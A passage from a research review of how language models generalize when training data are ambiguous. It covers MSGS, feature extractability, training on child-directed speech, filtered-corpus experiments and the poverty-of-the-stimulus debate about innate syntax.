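where TP and TN count the sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN count those it wrongly labels 1 and 0. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. If the correct labels and the model's answers are both evenly split, the score equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. A score of 0 shows no preference between the features, which may also mean that the model uses neither.

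A preference between two features is meaningful only if the model can use both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks, one per feature, with unambiguous labels. They excluded a model from the comparison if its correlation on either feature's control task was below 0.7.

They ran these tests on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They pretrained 12 versions on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base model, which had trained on about 30 billion words. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in all.

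Most models did almost perfectly on the controls, including those pretrained on very little text. The exceptions were adjectives and the "eager" construction, which models pretrained on less than 100 million words handled poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words favoured the surface features overall. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the linguistic features fairly regularly, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. A model can thus represent some linguistic features after 1 million words of pretraining but need more than 1 billion before it tends to prefer them.

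Warstadt and colleagues then measured how strong the surface preference was. In a method they call inoculation, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with examples whose labels followed the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one. Each training set had 10,000 examples, so 0.1% was ten examples.

| Pretraining text | Deciding examples needed before the linguistic feature began to prevail |
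|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already mixed at 0% |

Inoculation is a useful addition to the basic design because it can distinguish models that all choose the same rule on purely ambiguous data. Models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words looked much the same without inoculation, but adding it revealed that the preference changed gradually with more pretraining.

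The overall score combines very different results, because a model's "surface bias" depends on which surface feature the experimenter chooses. Most models preferred linguistic features to sentence length even without inoculation, but strongly preferred capital letters to linguistic features. Only RoBERTa-base usually favoured a linguistic feature over the word "the".

The amount of text may not be the only cause. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller corpora to prevent overfitting, and RoBERTa-base had also trained on news and web pages. The evidence for a linguistic preference at 30 billion words comes from this one pretrained model, so we can't tell from it how much the result would change with another pretraining seed.

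### Predicting the choice from extractability

The controls in MSGS show whether a model can use a feature, but not how easily. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that this ease matters, and that two quantities together predict which feature a model will use. In their terms, the target feature, t, determines the correct label, and the spurious feature, s, often accompanies it.

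The first quantity is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect the feature starting from the pretrained model. Lovering and colleagues measured it in bits, by the description-length method that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used for rules. A feature that is easy to extract has a short description length (MDL), so the relative extractability of the target feature is

MDL(s) / MDL(t),

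which is above 1 when the target feature is the easier of the two.

The second quantity is the evidence against the spurious feature. It is the share of training examples that have s without t,

|D(s only)| / |D|.

When this share is zero and t never appears alone, the data are fully ambiguous. Lovering and colleagues predicted that a model would need a smaller share when the target feature was easier to extract.

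They first tested this without pretraining, using an LSTM and sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2, and its description length was about 0.4 kilobits.

| Target feature | Description length |
|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 kilobits |
| Begins with the same number twice | 176 kilobits |
| Has the same number twice in a row anywhere | 242 kilobits |
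| Begins and ends with the same number | 398 kilobits |

The LSTM made no errors on the target "contains a 1" once 0.1% of the training examples had the spurious feature without the target. It still failed when the target was matching first and last numbers, even when such examples made up a large part of the data.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and a simpler recurrent model on 20 sets of English sentences. In one set, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the spurious one. Across these experiments, too, extractability and evidence correlated significantly with the models' use of the target feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning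 of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar relationship in GPT-2 fine-tuned with rewards.

Extractability could explain the delay in MSGS. Pretraining might first make a linguistic feature available and only much later make it as easy to use as the word "the" or a capital letter. But Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description length, so this remains a conjecture.

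Lovering and colleagues note that the correlation does not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. One could test this by training a model on parsing, to make syntactic features easier to extract, before fine-tuning it on the ambiguous task. The researchers measured extractability by training all of the model's parameters, so the measurement shows how fast the model learns each feature alone. It is not very surprising that a model tends to use the feature it learns faster alone when the two compete, but the result is still useful to an experimenter who wants a prediction before fine-tuning.

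Lovering and colleagues varied the evidence against the spurious feature, but their training data never include the target feature alone, so the data also fit the rule "label the sentence 1 if both features are present". A model can therefore learn from these data that the spurious feature is insufficient without learning that the target feature is enough.

### Depth, kind of text and amount of text

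Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which parts of pretraining give a model its hierarchical preference. They again used English questions and passives, and started with T5 models of different shapes, pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to do better, but the number of layers mattered more than the total number of parameters. Adding parameters as extra layers raised the share of entirely correct outputs more than five times as fast as adding them by widening the vectors that represent words.

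They then pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children from the CHILDES collection, or on about 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows how often these models fronted the main auxiliary, averaged over five fine-tuning seeds. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, and the first column gives the number of layers in each.

| Layers | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
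| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Increasing depth helped up to eight layers and made little difference after that. Increasing width helped only up to a point. Among eight-layer models trained on speech to children, the score rose from 62% in the narrowest to 73% at medium width, then fell to 57% in the widest. Murty and colleagues likewise found that intermediate depths worked best in networks trained from scratch.

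The kind of text made an even larger difference. Mueller and Linzen varied the size of each corpus to see how much text a model needed before it fronted the main auxiliary in more than half of the questions. Five million words of speech to children were more than enough. Models needed 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier vocabulary and sentences, and 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Models scored much higher on passives with all kinds of text, and 100 million words of Wikipedia were enough for 98%.

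Mueller and Linzen attribute the advantage of child-directed speech to its simplicity. Because the vocabulary is small, the same words recur in many contexts, and the structure of short sentences is easier to discover. Another possible reason is that child-directed speech contains many questions. About 30% of what adults say to young children consists of questions, according to the figures Pullum and Scholz used, while an encyclopedia contains few questions and many passives. This would fit the different results for the two tasks, but it wouldn't explain why models pretrained on Simple Wikipedia did better on questions than those pretrained on ordinary Wikipedia.

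Adding speech to children to 100 million words of other text did not help. The score fell from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text, although the speech alone gave 73%. The combined corpora contain every sentence of the speech, including any that provide direct evidence. The share of the text made up of such sentences seems to be what matters, as Qin and colleagues found for centre-embedded statements. Mueller and Linzen suggest training on the speech first and the larger corpus afterwards, but they did not test this.

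The comparison between speech and Wikipedia has two weaknesses. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration only once, so the five seeds cover only the variation in fine-tuning. They also chose the pretraining length that gave the best results on the transformation tasks for speech to children, then used it for Wikipedia. This may have favoured the speech, although they also gave Wikipedia the better of two vocabulary sizes. The difference at eight layers, 73% against 46%, is probably too large for this choice to explain, but smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

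### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

An experimenter can also put the ambiguous examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, as Wen and colleagues did with OLMo3. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One, davinci, had only general pretraining, and the other, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow instructions.

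Each prompt contained 16 examples. In one experiment, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The test items were positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Si and colleagues repeated this for many pairs of features, with three sets of examples and 1,200 test items per pair.

Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length, punctuation or topic. Neither had a clear preference on comments that might be toxic. They differed when deciding whether one sentence follows from another and when answering yes/no questions about a passage. On these two tasks, davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the intended task.

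This difference might mean that training a model to follow instructions biases it toward meaning over surface patterns. But Si and colleagues point out that instruction training may have included similar tasks, in which case text-davinci-002 could have applied what it learned from them. This is again the problem of direct evidence in earlier training, and developers of commercial models rarely publish the data needed to check for it.

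Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature, such as topic or length. They used meaningful labels ("short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1), gave an instruction, added an explanation after each example, or replaced half the ambiguous examples with deciding ones. The table shows how often the models then followed the alternative feature, averaged over all tasks.

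| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Deciding examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Even with eight deciding examples, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature only about half the time. A fine-tuned RoBERTa could change its preference when far fewer than half of its examples were deciding ones, though it had thousands of examples in total. Si and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt may work partly by helping a model recognize a task it has already learned. This would explain why a meaningful label could help more than deciding examples. Meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's use of topic in one pair of text types from 29% to 96%, but did not increase its use of sentence length or shared words.

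Si and colleagues collected these results from early models in January 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful when an experimenter has access to a model but can't fine-tune it.

### Carrying a preference into another language

The confound of direct evidence is easier to control if the evidence is in one language and the test in another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models first on English, German, Russian or Japanese Wikipedia, then on English Wikipedia. They used a parser to filter the second-stage text, removing all sentences with an embedded clause or with another noun between the subject and the verb. The remaining sentences fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun.

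In one condition, Yamaguchi and colleagues filtered the first language in the same way. In the other, half of the first-language text consisted of sentences with both an intervening noun and an embedded clause. The difference in English accuracy between the two conditions measures how much of the evidence carried over. They trained three seeds per condition and tested the models on 50,400 artificial minimal pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

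| First language | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Gain with 1,000 shared tokens | Gain with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.8 points | 0.8 points |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.1 points | −0.3 points |

The first two columns of scores come from models that used the same tokens for both languages wherever possible. These models showed a statistically credible gain for English and German but not for Russian or Japanese. The effect was small even for English, where both stages used the same language. On 130 pairs based on natural sentences, only English showed a credible gain.

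To test the role of vocabulary, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the second stage new token numbers, so that even "the" became an unknown word. The gain then almost disappeared, even when both stages were in English and the grammar was identical. Keeping 1,000 shared tokens was enough to restore it, though in the English case those tokens made up about 60% of the running text. The models apparently needed familiar words to apply what they had learned about agreement.

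During the second stage, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer's layers and let only its word vectors change, to preserve what the layers had learned from the first language. This probably made transfer harder. Models in ordinary multilingual training can adjust all their parameters and often train on several languages at once, so they may depend on shared vocabulary to a different degree.

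The gain may not come from a hierarchical rule alone, either. Subjects and verbs were on average 1.6 words apart in the filtered English text and 4.3 words apart in the text with evidence, so models trained on the text with evidence had more practice with long-distance relations of any kind. Japanese also has very few sentences in which a verb agrees with a subject across another noun. The low score for Japanese may mean that the text contained little evidence about agreement, rather than that the models failed to transfer it.

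## Using child-sized text and removing the direct evidence

A model pretrained on billions of words of web text may have had hundreds of times more language than a young child, so its success with questions is weak evidence about what a child could learn. Yang and colleagues collected estimates that put a child's exposure by age five at 6 to 60 million words. Experimenters can bring the model's situation closer to the child's by limiting the training text to the amount and kind of language that children hear, and by filtering out the deciding sentences so that the model has only indirect evidence to learn from.

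### Training on speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, limited the training text but left in any direct evidence it contained. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in the North American part of the CHILDES collection, after removing everything the children said. This left 8.5 million words, slightly below the range of 10 to 33 million that American children hear by the age of three. They trained each architecture with ten random seeds and chose its settings by how well it predicted held-out speech.

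The models learned the speech well, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The LSTMs averaged 20.1 and the transformers 19.7, compared with 24.4 for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences.

The models did much worse on questions. Yedetore and colleagues took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six questions from each by putting a copy of one of the two auxiliaries at the front and deleting one or neither of the originals. They recorded which of the six questions the model gave the highest probability.

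| Question | Auxiliary fronted | Auxiliary deleted | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | First | First | 1% | 1% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | First | Main | 39% | 31% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | First | Neither | 20% | 25% |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | Main | First | 14% | 16% |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | Main | Main | 12% | 6% |
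| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | Main | Neither | 14% | 21% |

The correct question is the fifth, and both types of model chose it less often than the 17% expected from picking at random. About 60% of the time they chose a question with the first auxiliary in front, but they almost never chose the first question in the table, which the linear rule produces. Their choices therefore tended to match the linear rule in which auxiliary was fronted, but not in which was deleted. The question they chose most often contains no odd sequence of neighbouring words, since "has seen a boy try" is ordinary English. Their choices may have depended on short stretches of words rather than on either rule.

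In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained the models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real yes/no questions from the same collection. The models nearly always got the first word right on new questions of the same kind. On artificial statements with a relative clause in the subject, they fronted the first auxiliary more often than the main auxiliary. With some pairs of auxiliaries, though, a model usually fronted the same one wherever it stood. With others, it produced an auxiliary that was not in the statement, much like Frank and Mathis's network. Training on the whole collection beforehand made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and transformers less so.

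These results seem to contradict Mueller and Linzen, whose eight-layer models fronted the main auxiliary 73% of the time after pretraining on 5 million words of speech to children and then training on the artificial question task. That task includes copying examples with a relative clause in the subject, but the training on real questions included no copying examples. Qin and colleagues found that copying examples of this kind largely determine which rule a transformer learns, so this difference may explain much of the conflict, although the two studies also used different architectures and objectives.

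### Four phenomena, with and without deciding sentences

Questions could be an unusually hard case, so Yang and colleagues tested them alongside three other phenomena that linguists have used to argue that children's input is too poor.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Will the woman who did read the letter leave? | Did the woman who read the letter will leave? |
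| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence, such as the "after" phrase here, that a question word cannot move out of. Binding concerns which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. "Want to" cannot shrink to "wanna" when the question word is the subject of the following verb, so English speakers accept "Who do you want to laugh?" but not the version in the table. The test has nine types of minimal pair, with 500 pairs of each.

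The training corpora had 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. Up to 50 million, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple stories, books and encyclopedia articles. At these sizes, Yang and colleagues made one version without the sentences that give direct evidence and a matching version with those sentences put back at their natural rate. They trained transformers and LSTMs with three seeds each, and a 5-gram model for comparison.

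Only questions and binding have deciding sentences that a filter can target. Using an automatic parser, Yang and colleagues removed every question that seemed to have a relative clause in its subject, and every sentence in which a word like "himself" followed at least two nouns or pronouns. They deliberately chose rules that would remove too much. In a check of 1,000 remaining sentences that might have decided the question rule, none did. A similar check for binding found six deciding sentences, which suggests that about 30 were left in 1.5 million sentences.

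The table shows how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training text and model | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, filtered, transformer | 68.2% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| 10 million words, unfiltered, transformer | 67.9% | 55.0% | 53.4% | 64.9% |
| 10 million words, filtered, 5-gram | 58.3% | 60.7% | 45.3% | 77.4% |
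| 50 million words, filtered, transformer | 72.2% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
| 50 million words, unfiltered, transformer | 76.2% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| 50 million words, filtered, 5-gram | 61.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 74.6% |
| 100 million words, unfiltered, transformer | 81.5% | 51.9% | 73.1% | 92.1% |

Trained on 10 million words of filtered text, the transformers beat chance on average on all four phenomena, but they did poorly on some sentence types. On islands formed by a relative clause, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", they chose the grammatical sentence only 37% of the time. On binding pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the nearest suitable noun is not always the right one, they scored 45%.

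Beating chance also doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about structure. At 10 million words, the 5-gram model, which cannot represent clauses, did as well as the transformers on "wanna" and better on questions. The transformers' clearest success was at 50 million words, where they beat the 5-gram model by 10 to 22 points on islands, binding and "wanna" but still trailed it on questions. Their question score stayed between 52% and 56% at every size, and at 100 million words it was indistinguishable from guessing.

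Adding direct evidence had no consistent effect. At the rate Yang and colleagues measured, the unfiltered 50-million-word corpus contains about 14,500 questions with a relative clause in the subject, twice as many as Pullum and Scholz thought a child would hear by age three. Yet including them changed the question score by less than half a point. The models may have been unable to learn from sentences this rare, so the result doesn't show that direct evidence would be useless to a better learner.

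The two versions differed most on phenomena that the filter did not target. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models did better on "wanna" with filtered text because removing other questions made "wanna" relatively more common. But the filter removed less than 0.3% of the sentences, so ordinary variation between seeds seems a better explanation. At 10 million words, the "wanna" score with unfiltered text had a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds.

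The filter itself is a more likely cause of the lower island scores. It removes every question with a relative clause in its subject, including sentences like "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?", the grammatical half of one type of island pair. The transformers trained on 30 million words scored 44% on that type with filtered text and 61% with unfiltered text. Experimenters who test several phenomena on one filtered corpus therefore need to check how each filter affects all of them.

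Yang and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia, and concluded that child-like text was better for learning questions, binding and "wanna". But at every size, the transformers scored several points higher on questions when trained on Wikipedia (59% to 61%) than when trained on child-like text.

They also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, a far larger commercial model from OpenAI, and asked it which sentence was grammatical. It scored above 90% on all nine types and above 96% on all three types of question. The pairs are therefore sound, and a language model can learn these distinctions from enough text. The result doesn't show whether a model can learn them from a child-sized amount of text, and answering a direct question is a different task from assigning probabilities.

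Children seem to need less text than transformers. Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that children's accuracy on binding rises from 57.5% at about age four to 89% at six. The transformers reached 73% after 100 million words. The comparison is rough because the children had to produce sentences or act them out. Crain and Nakayama's younger group formed 38% of their questions correctly, but they could not guess between two options as a model can on pairs, so their result is not worse than a model's 52%.

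### Adding a bias to the learner

If ordinary networks learn these phenomena too slowly, a suitable bias might help them learn faster. Yang and colleagues tested three biases on a small transformer, training each version with three seeds for ten passes through the filtered 10-million-word corpus.

- *Brackets first.* The network spent 2,000 steps on an artificial language of opening and closing brackets before it met any English. Matching brackets requires it to relate symbols that may be far apart, as matching subjects to verbs does.
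- *Attention guided by trees.* A parser supplied the grammatical structure of each training sentence, and training pushed the network to attend more to words that were close in that structure.
- *A memory that grows.* The network subtracted a penalty of rᵗ × distance from its attention to earlier words, where r = 0.6 and t is the number of passes so far. The penalty at first confines attention to nearby words, as a young child's limited memory might. By the tenth pass, rᵗ is 0.006 and the restriction has all but disappeared.

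The version with trees did best on three general collections of grammatical minimal pairs, followed by the one with growing memory. The differences were smaller and less consistent on the four poverty-of-the-stimulus phenomena, and no version helped with all four. Trees helped with questions and binding, and brackets combined with growing memory helped with islands.

A bias that improves a network's grammar in general therefore may not help when the input is consistent with more than one rule. Yang and colleagues tested only one implementation of each idea, at one size, so a different version might do better. Like McCoy and colleagues' tree network, the version with trees is also limited because a parser gives it some of the knowledge that a child would have to discover.

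### Removing a construction from ordinary text

Several studies have removed one construction from a largely natural corpus to see whether a model still learns it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and because the adjective comes before the number. It is also rare, with 2,448 examples in a corpus of 11.5 million utterances.

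They trained transformers on the 100-million-word corpus with and without these examples, using three seeds and repeating other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. In the test, a model had to rate each correct phrase above four corrupted versions of it:

- "a five beautiful days" (wrong order)
- "beautiful five days" (no article)
- "a five days" (no adjective)
- "a beautiful days" (no number).

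Models trained on text that included the construction succeeded on about 70% of the test phrases, and models trained without it succeeded on 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that rated the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, still well below 47%. Models that used only counts of two-word or four-word sequences scored 0%.

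A filter might miss some examples, and a few could be enough to learn from. Misra and Mahowald tested this with phrases in an impossible order, such as "five beautiful a days". In one version of the corpus, they replaced all the real phrases they had found with impossible ones. In another, they replaced only 300 and left the other real phrases in place. They chose 300 as a deliberately high guess at how many examples a filter might miss. Even models trained on the full set of impossible phrases learned them less well (37%) than other models learned the real construction without seeing it. The version with 300 replacements did not change the conclusion. Something in the text other than missed examples was evidently making "a beautiful five days" plausible.

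They found part of the explanation by removing related constructions as well. In "a few days is all we need", a plural measurement behaves like a singular noun, just as "five days" does after "a". Removing such sentences made the unseen phrases 36.5% less probable on average, while removing the same amount of unrelated text had little effect. When models were trained on the construction itself, they generalized better from varied examples than from repetitions of a few, which matches what Qin and colleagues found for centre-embedded sentences.

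Abhinav Patil and co-authors applied the same idea more widely in 2024, under the name Filtered Corpus Training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the direct evidence from a Wikipedia corpus and trained new models on what was left. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that the effect on the models' grammatical judgments was small. But the results depend on what counts as direct evidence. For passives and some plurals, the filters removed the construction only where it contained the words used in the test. Those models could still learn the construction from sentences with other words, so their success required less generalization than learning a rule with no examples of it.

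### Finding the sentences that do the work

Patil and co-authors' results show that indirect evidence must exist, but not where it is. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it without deciding in advance what it should look like. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a set of minimal pairs. Retraining the model millions of times, each time without one sentence, would be impractical, so they used an approximation known as an influence function:

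change in f when sentence i is left out ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here f measures the model's error on the minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the error on sentence i, and q is the gradient of f. H describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a sentence has a large influence if learning to predict it also improves the model's grammatical preference.

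For each of the 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the models. For every phenomenon in all five models they tested, accuracy on new minimal pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon hardly affected the others, so these sentences were not simply useful for learning English in general.

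The influential sentences shared little vocabulary with the test pairs but resembled them in structure. Dai and colleagues broke each filter into its structural conditions and found that these sentences met some of those conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Many of the same sentences were also influential for related phenomena.

In the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 influential indirect sentences reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. The comparison is biased towards indirect evidence, because the direct sentences were chosen at random and others like them stayed in the corpus. The largest drops also came mostly from phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as the use of words like "ever" in questions, where accuracy was only 31% before any removal. For such phenomena, a large drop may mean that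 the models' preference was fragile rather than that the removed sentences were especially important.

### Word-order preferences that resemble those of people

The studies above tested rules that English speakers follow, and a model could have picked up clues to them from other English text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) tests a preference that also appears when people learn made-up languages. Participants learn phrases with one modifier, the equivalents of "dogs two" and "dogs fluffy", and then have to use several modifiers together. They tend to put the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then a word like "these". English has the same arrangement in "these two fluffy dogs", and so do about 82% of the 576 languages in one survey, in some cases as a mirror image.

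Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained transformers of three sizes on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with five seeds per size. They rewrote every noun phrase that had more than one kind of modifier, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another. After training, they compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible modifier orders in 150 test phrases. The smallest models preferred the human-like order in 76% of the phrases, the middle-sized models in 73% and the largest in 70%.

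The strength of association between each modifier and its noun did not account for the models' choices. Adjectives in the corpus were more closely tied to particular nouns than numbers were, so a learner that puts the most closely tied word next to the noun would tend to put the adjective there. But predictions based on strength of association matched the models' preferences only 52% to 54% of the time.

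Some useful evidence probably remained because the filter didn't count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" could stay in the text. A model that treats "these" like "the" could learn from such phrases that "these" comes before a number. The models did best on that combination (80% to 94%) and worst on "these" with an adjective, where people's preference is typically strongest. The similar ordering in models and people may therefore have different causes. The study shows that a network can acquire most of this preference without seeing the modifiers together, but the training text was ordinary adult English rather than a made-up language or a child's input.

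### The dispute about innateness

Neural networks matter to the debate about how children learn grammar because they seem to have no built-in grammar. If a network succeeds when trained on the input a child receives, children's bias need not come from innate knowledge of syntax. If it fails, that input may be too poor on its own.

In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) base their argument on networks' failures. They respond to Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy, who had concluded that networks learn from text alone how English moves question words, including the island restrictions. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "with" the gap. Lan and colleagues agree that networks link fillers and gaps in simple sentences, but they tested two cases in which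 a second gap makes an otherwise forbidden gap acceptable.

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | She knows who Tom's dancing with will annoy soon. | She knows who Tom's dancing with will annoy you soon. |
| Across-the-board movement | She knows who Tom met last week and will annoy soon. | She knows who Tom met last week and will annoy you soon. |

They tested seven models on thousands of such pairs. The two smallest, from Yedetore and colleagues, were trained on text equivalent to ten months of a child's experience, and two others were trained on Wikipedia text equivalent to eight years. A model passed if it assigned "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did best, passing 41% of the pairs for parasitic gaps and 72% for across-the-board movement. No other model passed more than 18% for parasitic gaps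 or 30% for across-the-board movement.

The models may simply have preferred "annoy you" because it is a common phrase. Lan and colleagues therefore also asked whether "who" at the start of the sentence made a gap more likely than "that" did. With Δ = log P(soon) − log P(you), a model passed this test if

Δ after "who" > Δ after "that".

Most models did better on this measure, but only GPT-3 and another large model, GPT-J, scored convincingly. Both had trained on at least 100 human lifetimes' worth of language.

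A network may fail because the text lacks the necessary evidence or because the network cannot use it. To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues retrained one transformer after adding 200 artificial sentences with the missing constructions, and their grammatical counterparts without gaps, to the Wikipedia text. On the comparison of "who" with "that", its score rose from 57% to 97% for across-the-board movement and from 14% to 66% for parasitic gaps. They tentatively conclude that the network could learn the pattern but that the original text contained too little evidence of it.

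This experiment isn't enough to support the conclusion. It used one seed, and the added sentences shared their opening and many of their words with the test sentences. Lan and colleagues point out that a model could pass the comparison just by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you", and the added sentences would teach it those associations. On the simpler test, the retrained network still chose the right continuation for only 5% of parasitic gaps. Learning from the added examples also doesn't prove that the original text had no indirect evidence, because a better learner might have found some.

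Later results suggest that poor training text may not fully explain these failures. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan et al., 2025) tested eight models on another restriction, which allows "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" All eight performed near chance. They included Meta's Llama 3.2, which had trained on the equivalent of more than 800,000 years of language, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain its failure. The model may be poor at learning this kind of rule, or word frequency may have affected the result, because part of the test compared the probabilities of different words, such as "loves" and "Sue".

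Ziv and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from the failures. They argue that researchers who treat language models as stand-ins for a learner without innate syntax have not specified that learner exactly, and that the models' performance so far gives those researchers' theory no support. It is fair to ask for a precise specification, but the argument doesn't rule out that such a learner could succeed.

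Yedetore and colleagues set out four positions on what it takes to generalize as children do from the speech they hear:

1. Any learner would do so.
2. Any learner that captures the statistical patterns of the speech would do so.
3. Some general-purpose learners would do so and others would not.
4. Only a learner with a hierarchical bias would do so.

The first is clearly false, and their own models are counterexamples to the second. The results don't distinguish between the last two, but Yedetore and colleagues favour the fourth. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text, so they should have found clear evidence if it was there. This assumes that the networks were trained for long enough. According to Lan and colleagues, Yedetore and colleagues stopped training once performance on held-out text had failed to improve for more than two passes. Murty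 and colleagues' transformers adopted the hierarchical rule only long after their held-out performance had stopped improving, though they were trained on artificial sentences.

A single network without innate syntax that learned a rule from a child's input would disprove the claim that no such learner could, but a network's failure would not prove that claim. Yang and colleagues offer their above-chance scores as evidence against the claim. The scores at 50 million words are reasonable evidence for simple islands and part of binding, but not for questions, where counting word sequences worked better. Misra and Mahowald have stronger evidence of learning without examples, but it comes from a rare construction and from twice as much text as the upper end of most estimates of what a five-year-old has heard.

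Even a complete success would not show that children learn the same way, or that the network had no relevant bias. Lan and colleagues note that engineers have spent decades adjusting these designs to do well on language, so any hidden bias is more likely to help with grammar than to hinder it. A network's failures are therefore stronger evidence about what the text can teach than its successes, which may partly reflect that bias.

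## Judging what a result shows about bias

A generalization score measures how particular trained networks handled particular sentences. A claim about inductive bias is broader because it concerns which generalization the learner favors whenever the data leave the choice open. Ambiguous training data don't change the odds that an ideal Bayesian learner assigns to the competing generalizations, so its preference after training is its bias.

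Examples that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear rule change the odds quickly. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the hierarchical rule and expects 5% of examples to follow the wrong rule by mistake. A question like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" then has a probability of 0.95 if the hierarchical rule is right and 0.05 if the linear rule is right. Each such example multiplies the odds in favor of the hierarchical rule by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

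| Deciding examples | Odds for the hierarchical rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 19 to 100 | 16% |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 69 to 1 | 99% |

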